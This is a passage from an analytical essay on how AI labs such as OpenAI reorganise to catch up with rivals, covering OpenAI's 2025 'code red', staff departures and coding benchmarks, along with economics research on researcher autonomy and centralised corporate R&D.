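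Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, followed a similar course. French-Owen, who helped launch it, recalled that OpenAI had three or four separate prototypes before it decided to release one. The chosen team quickly got help from elsewhere and built the product in seven weeks. Bolton and Farrell would count the extra prototypes as duplication, but the company may have learned from them which approach was worth backing.

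French-Owen was an engineer who knew his own project much better than he knew the rest of the lab. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, gave a similar account in *Joining OpenAI at 10* in December 2025. She wrote that OpenAI had never planned to build a consumer business and had stayed focused on research. Simo was an executive writing for the company's tenth anniversary, so she had good reason to describe it favorably.

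Neither account rules out large bets by leadership, such as the ones David Luan remembered from before GPT-3. OpenAI seems to have been good at switching from many small efforts to one large one, which Brain's credit system made difficult. The switch required both authority and ideas that no senior manager had ordered.

### The "code red" of December 2025

Google took the lead in model quality when it released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, but Gemini had 650 million monthly users, fewer than ChatGPT had each week.

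On 1 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, reports that he wanted more resources for ChatGPT, to make it faster, more reliable and better suited to each user. OpenAI would delay other projects, including advertising, agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Altman also encouraged staff to move temporarily between teams.

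OpenAI made a more serious attempt to focus than Google did in its first response to ChatGPT, because OpenAI listed things to stop, whereas Google planned a long list of new products. Delaying advertising was the most expensive choice, because OpenAI was spending far more than it earned.

Altman promised to release a reasoning model the following week. The model had beaten Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI released it as GPT-5.2 on 11 December and released a new image generator five days later. Altman said he expected the emergency to end in January. That month, OpenAI announced that it would begin testing advertisements.

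GPT-5.2 matched Gemini 3 Pro with a score of 73 on the third version of the Intelligence Index, according to Aigazine. On the fourth version, released in January, GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 51 (*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*). In model performance, OpenAI took 23 days to catch up with Google.

The code red can't have produced GPT-5.2, since a lab needs months to train a model like that and Altman already had the test results when he wrote the memo. At most it brought the release forward. The memo more likely affected ChatGPT itself, including its speed and reliability, which engineers can improve in a few weeks. Altman admitted that the experience of using ChatGPT needed major improvement even with a better model. Nobody has published a comparison showing how much his order improved it.

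OpenAI had little reason to hesitate. A better model would replace its own older model without reducing what subscribers paid, so the replacement effect barely applied. OpenAI also had the staff, the chips and a nearly finished product, and unlike Google in 2022, it had no search business to risk.

### Less room for other research

Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. The Irish Times, which carried the report as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), names three people who left over the change: Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research; Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave; and the economist Tom Cunningham. According to TechBriefly (2026), the teams behind OpenAI's video and image generators were short of resources, and the company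 closed several projects that did not involve language.

Tworek's case is the most relevant to researcher autonomy. He had spent seven years at OpenAI and led its work on reasoning. He wanted to study continuous learning, in which a model learns from new data without forgetting what it knew. People close to him said OpenAI's leaders refused his requests for staff and compute, and that this led to a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Briefly's *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*). Tworek left in January, a month after the code red, so the dispute had probably begun before it.

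If a vice president with a successful record could not get enough chips for an idea, a junior researcher with a similar idea probably had little chance. The refusal might still have been correct, because Pachocki could see competing requests that Tworek could not. But reasoning models also began as uncertain research at OpenAI, before every large lab adopted them. The company may have become less willing to support the kind of work that once put it ahead.

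Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that the company remained committed to long-term foundational research. He argued that putting research into use improves the science by "speeding up feedback, learning cycles, and rigor". This is a reasonable defence of research on language models, which hundreds of millions of people use every week, but it applies less well to researchers whose ideas are years from a product.

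Chen and the people who left may both be right. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 30 for experimental research. A year later it has 300 units and uses 45. Managers can truthfully say that research gets 50% more compute. But if a convincing experiment now needs three times as much compute, the lab can run only half as many and will reject more researchers' requests.

In a podcast interview reported by The Decoder, Tworek also said that the large labs were all refining the same transformer technology and selling products that barely differed. He wanted to do risky fundamental research, which he thought was no longer possible at a company that prioritised user growth. He also thought Google had caught up because OpenAI stumbled. If he is right, Google's reorganisation deserves a little less credit for closing the gap.

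Each lab can have a good reason to copy the leader and leave unusual ideas to others. When every lab does this, there may be nobody with a very large computing cluster testing the alternatives. LeCun left Meta to work on world models two months before Tworek left OpenAI, and start-ups now explore some of these alternatives. A start-up is free to choose an unfashionable project, but it will usually have far fewer chips to test it with.

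### OpenAI and Anthropic's lead in coding

OpenAI faced competition from Anthropic as well as from Gemini 3. Anthropic had released Claude Code in February 2025, three months before OpenAI released Codex, and became the favourite of many programmers and business customers. It had chosen a narrower market than OpenAI and served it well, and OpenAI had to catch up there.

By July 2026 OpenAI had a product comparable to Claude Code. In an Artificial Analysis ranking of models and coding tools used together, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 80 and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code scored 77. OpenAI caught up within 17 months of Claude Code's launch, and possibly several months sooner, since the older GPT-5.5 scored 76. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 69 in a tool made by another company.

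Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* describes broad enthusiasm for GPT-5.6. OpenAI released the model in the same week that Simo, the company's second most senior executive, announced that she would step down because of a chronic illness. Several other leaders, including Tworek, had left that year. The July release was still good, but many of those who left had probably worked on it before leaving, as with Gemini 4.

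OpenAI did not keep the lead in coding. Lee, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, broke down Epoch's overall measure of ability by subject. GPT-6 Astra led overall with 166 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering, against 167 for Claude Fable 5.1 (Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). If OpenAI had devoted the whole lab to catching Anthropic in coding, its best model would probably not be strongest in mathematics. OpenAI seems to have improved at coding while continuing to spend heavily on other abilities.

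A harder test in October gave a similar result. Its 132 tasks come from open-source projects, and an AI passes a task only if the project's maintainers would accept its change. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46 percent and GPT-6 Astra 42 percent, a difference of about five tasks. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra also passed 42 percent. On the full index, GPT-6.1 Sol came within three points of Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost per task.

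Many customers would consider products with such close scores comparable, particularly if one costs much less. OpenAI caught up with Anthropic in coding but didn't clearly pass it, using Codex, which it had been developing since before the code red. The scores can't show how much of this progress came from Altman moving people to the problem and how much came from general improvements in OpenAI's models.

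### Redirecting a lab or building a new one

OpenAI answered Google by giving new priorities to people who already worked together. Meta decided its existing team could not do the job and built another one around new leaders. OpenAI took 23 days to release a comparable model, and Meta took nine months to release its first. The difference is mostly because OpenAI had a strong model almost ready when Altman wrote his memo, while Zuckerberg started from Llama 4.

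Suppose an existing team can improve its model by 1 point a month, while a new lab would deliver nothing for nine months and then improve by 3 points a month. The new lab would overtake the existing team after thirteen and a half months. A firm that is only a few weeks behind would be foolish to start again, but one whose team has lost the chief executive's trust, and whose last model disappointed nearly everyone, has much less to lose by waiting.

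Before the new lab has produced anything, the managers must also guess correctly that it will improve faster. Zuckerberg could improve his chances by hiring people who had already built good models elsewhere. That method works less well if every firm that falls behind tries it, because they would all be bidding for the same few experts. OpenAI lost dozens of top researchers to Meta and to Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by its former technology chief, so Meta recovered partly by taking researchers from the company it was trying to catch.

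## What studies of many firms and scientists find

Google, Meta and OpenAI each released a better model after their leaders concentrated people and compute on one goal. These cases do not show that the concentration caused the improvement, and a few more like them would not either. One reason is that people choose which firms to study by how things turned out. Vuori and Huy studied Nokia because it had collapsed. Few scholars would study a phone maker that reorganised in 2008 and carried on much as before.

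Suppose 100 firms fall behind a rival. Half of them centralise and half do not, and ten in each half recover, so centralising makes no difference. If journalists write about all ten recoveries that followed a dramatic order from the chief executive but only two of the others, their readers will know of ten recoveries with central direction and two without it.

Reverse causation is the other main problem, because firms often reorganise when they are already in trouble. Suppose 60 percent of firms that are slightly behind recover, 20 percent of firms that are far behind recover, and pooling resources raises either rate by 10 percentage points. If only the firms that are far behind pool their resources, 30 percent of them will recover, compared with 60 percent of the rest, and pooling will look harmful even though it helps.

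The bias can also make a reorganisation look better than it was. A chief executive usually acts after unusually bad results, some of which would have improved anyway. OpenAI's code red and Google's reorganisation of August 2026 both came when a better model was already on its way.

Researchers can reduce these problems by studying many firms or people, including unremarkable ones, and comparing those that changed with similar ones that did not. Ideally, the changes would be assigned at random, but chief executives choose whether to reorganise, so economists have to rely on careful matching or, more often, on statistical controls for things like size and industry.

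### Scientists with more time and freedom

The best evidence on researcher autonomy comes from academic biology. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared two ways of funding American life scientists. Most depend on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research. A typical NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a particular project. Grant panels often insist on preliminary results and judge applicants harshly if their last project failed.

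The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit, funds people instead of projects. It appoints scientists for about five years, usually renews their appointments at least once, and lets them drop one idea for another. If it ends an appointment, it keeps funding the scientist for two more years so that they can find other money.

In 1980 NIH reviewers advised Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, to drop one of the three projects in his application, a method for altering chosen genes in mammals' cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for techniques that grew out of the work. He has written that his funding would have stopped without strong results in time. People remember this story because it ended well, so it has the same weakness as the stories about firms.

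Azoulay and colleagues began with 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and a comparison group of 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who worked in similar fields but still needed ordinary grants. They dropped people in either group who had no reasonable match in the other, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI scientists, and compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

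By the study's preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent, the number among the most-cited 5 percent by 55 percent, and the number among the most-cited 1 percent by about 96 percent. The HHMI scientists also failed more often, publishing 35 percent more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment, after adjusting for year of publication. They moved to newer topics and returned less often to their old ones.

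The HHMI scientists had both more great successes and more failures, as the theory of exploration predicts. The extra failures are also some evidence that HHMI did more than pick people who were going to do well anyway, since simply picking rising stars would not be expected to produce more failures. Selection is still the study's main weakness. The scientists' output was already rising just before their appointments, and a good panel might recognise people who are about to try something risky. Such people would have had more successes and more failures on any kind of grant.

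The HHMI scientists pulled ahead only four or five years after the appointments. For the first three years, the two groups produced about the same number of highly cited papers. Google took about one year to match ChatGPT's model and three to pass it. If industrial research works at a similar pace, a firm that gives its researchers more freedom when a rival launches a product should not expect that freedom to help it respond to that rival.

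### Autonomy or better funding terms?

Besides freedom, HHMI's scientists had longer appointments, a gentle first review, detailed feedback, prestige and generous budgets, and Azoulay and colleagues cannot say how much each contributed. Prestige probably explains little, because in related research the honour of an HHMI appointment had only a very modest effect on citations to papers the scientists had already written.

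A stronger objection is that the HHMI scientists did not publish more papers per dollar of funding than the others. Azoulay and colleagues reply that papers per dollar is a poor measure if highly creative ideas are scarce, and that the shift to new topics does not depend on how much anyone published. Both points are fair, but a firm with a fixed stock of compute still has to consider what it gets from each chip.

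Both groups of scientists also chose their own subjects. An NIH panel can refuse to fund a project, but it cannot order a biologist to work on something else, whereas Larry Page could order an engineer to work on Google+. The study therefore compares scientists who had a lot of freedom with scientists who had somewhat less. Top-down direction could have a larger effect than the study found, or a different kind of effect, because a manager who gives orders can also supply a hundred colleagues and a computing cluster.

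The freedom HHMI gave scientists was also conditional. It ended 15.5 percent of appointments after the first term and about 28 percent of the remaining ones after the second, so roughly four in ten scientists lost their appointment within two terms. Their achievements clearly affected the second decision but not the first. These terms are stricter than those of the guaranteed share of chips that Noam Shazeer defended at Google Brain. HHMI also takes only exceptional scientists, and the same terms might help an average researcher much less.

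### Two meanings of "centralised" research

In studies of corporate research, the word "centralised" can mislead because it does not specify whether senior managers or researchers choose the projects inside a central laboratory. *The Organization of R&D in American Corporations* (Arora, Belenzon and Rios, 2011) calls research and development (R&D) centralised when headquarters funds and manages it, typically in a corporate laboratory, and decentralised when the managers of divisions or subsidiaries decide which projects to fund.

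Google Brain and DeepMind were both centralised in this sense, since neither belonged to a product division such as YouTube. But Google Brain's researchers set their own agenda, while DeepMind's leaders directed it closely. Evidence that centralised research has benefits therefore doesn't show that top-down direction does. The benefits may even come from a bottom-up culture, if scientists in central laboratories usually have more freedom than those in product divisions.

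The chemical company Du Pont tried both central and divisional research. In the 1920s it gave each of its businesses a research division. The cellulose division then invented Duco, a very successful lacquer that was a better fit for the paints and varnish division, and the central research organisation had to do further work before anyone could use it on furniture. By 1928 central research was dominant again.

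Du Pont's rayon researchers could work only on fibres made from cellulose. In 1933 a research manager complained that in about ten years they had looked beyond immediate manufacturing and sales problems only twice. Broader, central research led to nylon. Du Pont's chemists called the laboratory for fundamental research "Purity Hall", a name that suggests executives did not assign its projects.

IBM's experience with databases is closer to Google's with the transformer. IBM's scientists laid the foundations of relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Its own database division seems to have been unaware of their work until Larry Ellison's start-up, which became Oracle, took the idea from their publications. Arora and colleagues doubt that a laboratory run by a product division would have developed the idea. But the distance between central research and the division also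 made it harder for IBM to use the discovery.

### What the patents show

Economists usually judge corporate research by its patents and how often later patents cite them. In *R&D, organization structure, and the development of corporate technological knowledge*, Argyres and Silverman (2004) proposed that central research makes it easier to coordinate work across a firm, and so leads to inventions with more influence on later technology. They studied 71 large American corporations and found that decentralised research had less impact and was narrower in scope. The sample is small, and firms with more promising science may be more likely to set up a central laboratory.

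Arora and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 1,290 listed American firms and almost 595,000 patents granted between 1975 and 2007. They measured decentralisation by the share of a firm's patents held by its subsidiaries rather than the parent company. They also recorded whether the firm had a central laboratory and whether an inventor of each patent lived near it. Patents held by parent companies received more citations, relied more on scientific papers, and influenced a wider range of technologies than those held by subsidiaries.

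The estimates in the table adjust for industry and several other differences between firms. The middle column compares a firm whose subsidiaries hold about a third of its patents, the average share, with one whose subsidiaries hold none.

| | Average share of patents held by subsidiaries | At least one central laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| R&D spending | 10% lower | 17% higher |
| Patents, for a given amount of past R&D | 5% lower | 20% higher |
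| Market value | 8.5% higher | 14% higher |

Decentralised firms do less research and get fewer patents from it, yet they are worth more. Arora and colleagues explain this by comparing the least valuable project each kind of firm would accept. Suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 8 to one division and 5 to the rest of the firm. The division's manager will reject it, although the firm would gain 3. A central laboratory would accept it, but might also accept a project that costs the same and is worth only 6 to the whole firm, because its researchers find it interesting. Divisions accept too few projects, so even the least valuable ones they accept tend to be worth more than they cost, while central laboratories may accept too many.

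They describe this risk as "capture" of a central laboratory by its own researchers, and their small estimate of its effect is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring what researcher autonomy costs a firm. A firm that got an average share of its patents from central laboratories, 27 percent, was worth about 2.5 percent less than a similar firm that got none that way. Having a central laboratory was still associated with a higher value. Investors may also have misjudged which research would be profitable, and the study did not measure how much freedom the researchers had.

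These estimates don't show what would happen if a firm changed its structure. Firms with rich technical opportunities have more reason to build a central laboratory, so those opportunities could explain both the laboratory and the high market value. The firms in the sample also changed their organisation very little, so Arora and colleagues could not compare the same firm before and after a change. Some patents belong to subsidiaries for tax or legal reasons, though the economists corrected for the most obvious tax cases.

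The finding that decentralised firms spend less on R&D may not hold everywhere. Arora and colleagues mention an earlier study of mostly small Italian manufacturers in which decentralised firms spent more. That study counted authority over finance and administration as well as research, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing.

Acquisitions account for part of the higher value of decentralised firms. In *Make, Buy, Organize* (2014), Arora, Belenzon and Rios again found that centralised firms invested more in research and patented more per dollar. These firms got more of their value from their own research, while decentralised firms relied more on outside knowledge. A firm that is behind may therefore have to choose between building technology itself and buying it from others, and its structure may affect which it does well.

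Argyres, Rios and Silverman (2019) studied what happened when firms changed their formal R&D structure, rather than only comparing different firms at a single time. Centralised R&D seems to help partly because it connects more of a firm's researchers, which makes it easier to combine what they know. This fits Jeff Dean's complaint that Google had divided its best people as well as its chips. But the firms in the study chose when to reorganise, so reverse causation remains possible.

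Pay may also affect what a central laboratory produces. Lerner and Wulf (2007), in *Innovation and Incentives*, studied American corporations that, in the late 1980s, began to tie their research chiefs' pay to company results. Among firms with centralised R&D, those that gave their research chiefs more long-term incentives, such as stock options, had patents that were cited more often. Short-term incentives showed no such link, and neither kind seemed to matter in firms with decentralised R&D.

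A firm might therefore reduce the risk of capture without telling researchers which projects to do, by giving its research chief a reason to care about the company's future. The study is weak evidence for this, because a company that expects good inventions may be more willing to pay its research chief in shares, and a talented chief may prefer shares. A chief with a large shareholding might also start telling researchers which projects to do.

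### Delegation in the Great Recession

Patent studies reveal little about firms that have to act quickly. *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) compares how centralised and decentralised firms coped with the recession that began in 2008. It uses one dataset on firms in ten rich countries and another on workplaces in the United States. The study defines a decentralised firm as one whose headquarters has given more power to its plant managers.

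Aghion, Bloom and colleagues found that in the industries the recession hit hardest, firms that had delegated more power to plant managers beforehand did better than centralised ones. They point out that in theory a crisis could favour either kind of firm. Plant managers may resist closing projects and dismissing staff, which is a reason for headquarters to decide. But conditions also become less predictable, and a plant manager may notice the changes first.

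This design deals with reverse causation better than the patent studies do. The firms had delegated power before the recession, so the recession cannot have caused them to delegate. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues also measured changes in exports for a whole industry in each country, so a badly run firm could not make its own crisis look worse by losing sales. The main weakness is that decentralised firms may have differed in other ways. For example, headquarters may delegate more to unusually good plant managers, who are useful in a recession. The economists expect decentralisation to be the worse choice in many circumstances.

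Like a rival's product lead, a fall in demand requires managers to decide quickly which projects to stop, without knowing what customers will want a year later. The study's results were similar when it measured turbulence by how fast products came and went in an industry, which is closer to a technology firm's situation than a general recession is.

The differences between a recession and a rival's product lead are probably more important for a firm like Google. In a recession, much of the useful information is scattered among plants and their customers, whereas a chief executive can see directly from a rival's launch what people want. A plant manager can often cut output or change a product without help from other plants, but one research team cannot train a very large model on its own share of the chips. A recession also hurts most firms in an industry at once, so a firm can do well by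 shrinking less than the others, while a firm that is behind a rival has to make something new.

Delegating to plant managers also does not give researchers more autonomy, since a powerful plant manager may tell everyone in the plant exactly what to do. The result is a good reason not to assume that every emergency calls for decisions at headquarters, but it is little help in deciding how an AI lab should divide its compute.

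### Theory without a direct test

The evidence is strongest for the prediction that freer researchers will explore more widely, although it comes from universities and hospitals. Studies also give reasonable support to the idea that divisions neglect research that would mostly benefit someone else. Arora and colleagues found that research was more centralised in telecommunications, electronics and computing, where products combine many parts that have to work together, than in drugs and chemicals. This pattern would be expected if firms centralise to coordinate.

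Researchers have only indirectly tested Bolton and Farrell's prediction that urgency favours a central decision. The results from 2008 do not contradict it, because Bolton and Farrell make an exception where people lower down know much more than headquarters, as plant managers may in a recession. Igami's disk-drive estimate remains the most direct measurement of the replacement effect.

None of these studies measured catch-up time, so they do not test the claim that matters most for Google, that pooling people and compute helps a firm catch up faster when a rival has already shown what to build. A test would need a list of product leads in many industries, including leads that are now little known, with the dates of each rival's launch and each incumbent's first comparable product, and a record of whether the incumbent moved budgets and staff. It would also have to account for how far behind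 each firm was when it reorganised.

These studies also leave several other predictions untested. The HHMI study cannot test Aghion and Tirole's argument about the harm of overruling researchers, because neither group had a manager who could do so. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein recommend freedom early in a project and direction later. Testing this would require following many ideas from their first experiment until they became products or were abandoned. None of the studies counted how many people could veto a launch, so they cannot separate the effect of central direction from the effect of removing reviews.

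The company data also predate ChatGPT. Few of the firms had to divide one very expensive computing cluster among their researchers, and patents are a poor measure of research at labs that keep many of their best results secret.

An AI lab could run its own test of researcher autonomy. When it has more good proposals than spare chips, it could choose at random among those it rates about equally, give the winners chips and leave them alone, and later compare their work with that of the losers. HHMI's results suggest waiting at least five years before judging. This method would not work for testing pooling, because no firm trains enough flagship models to assign some of them to a central team at random.
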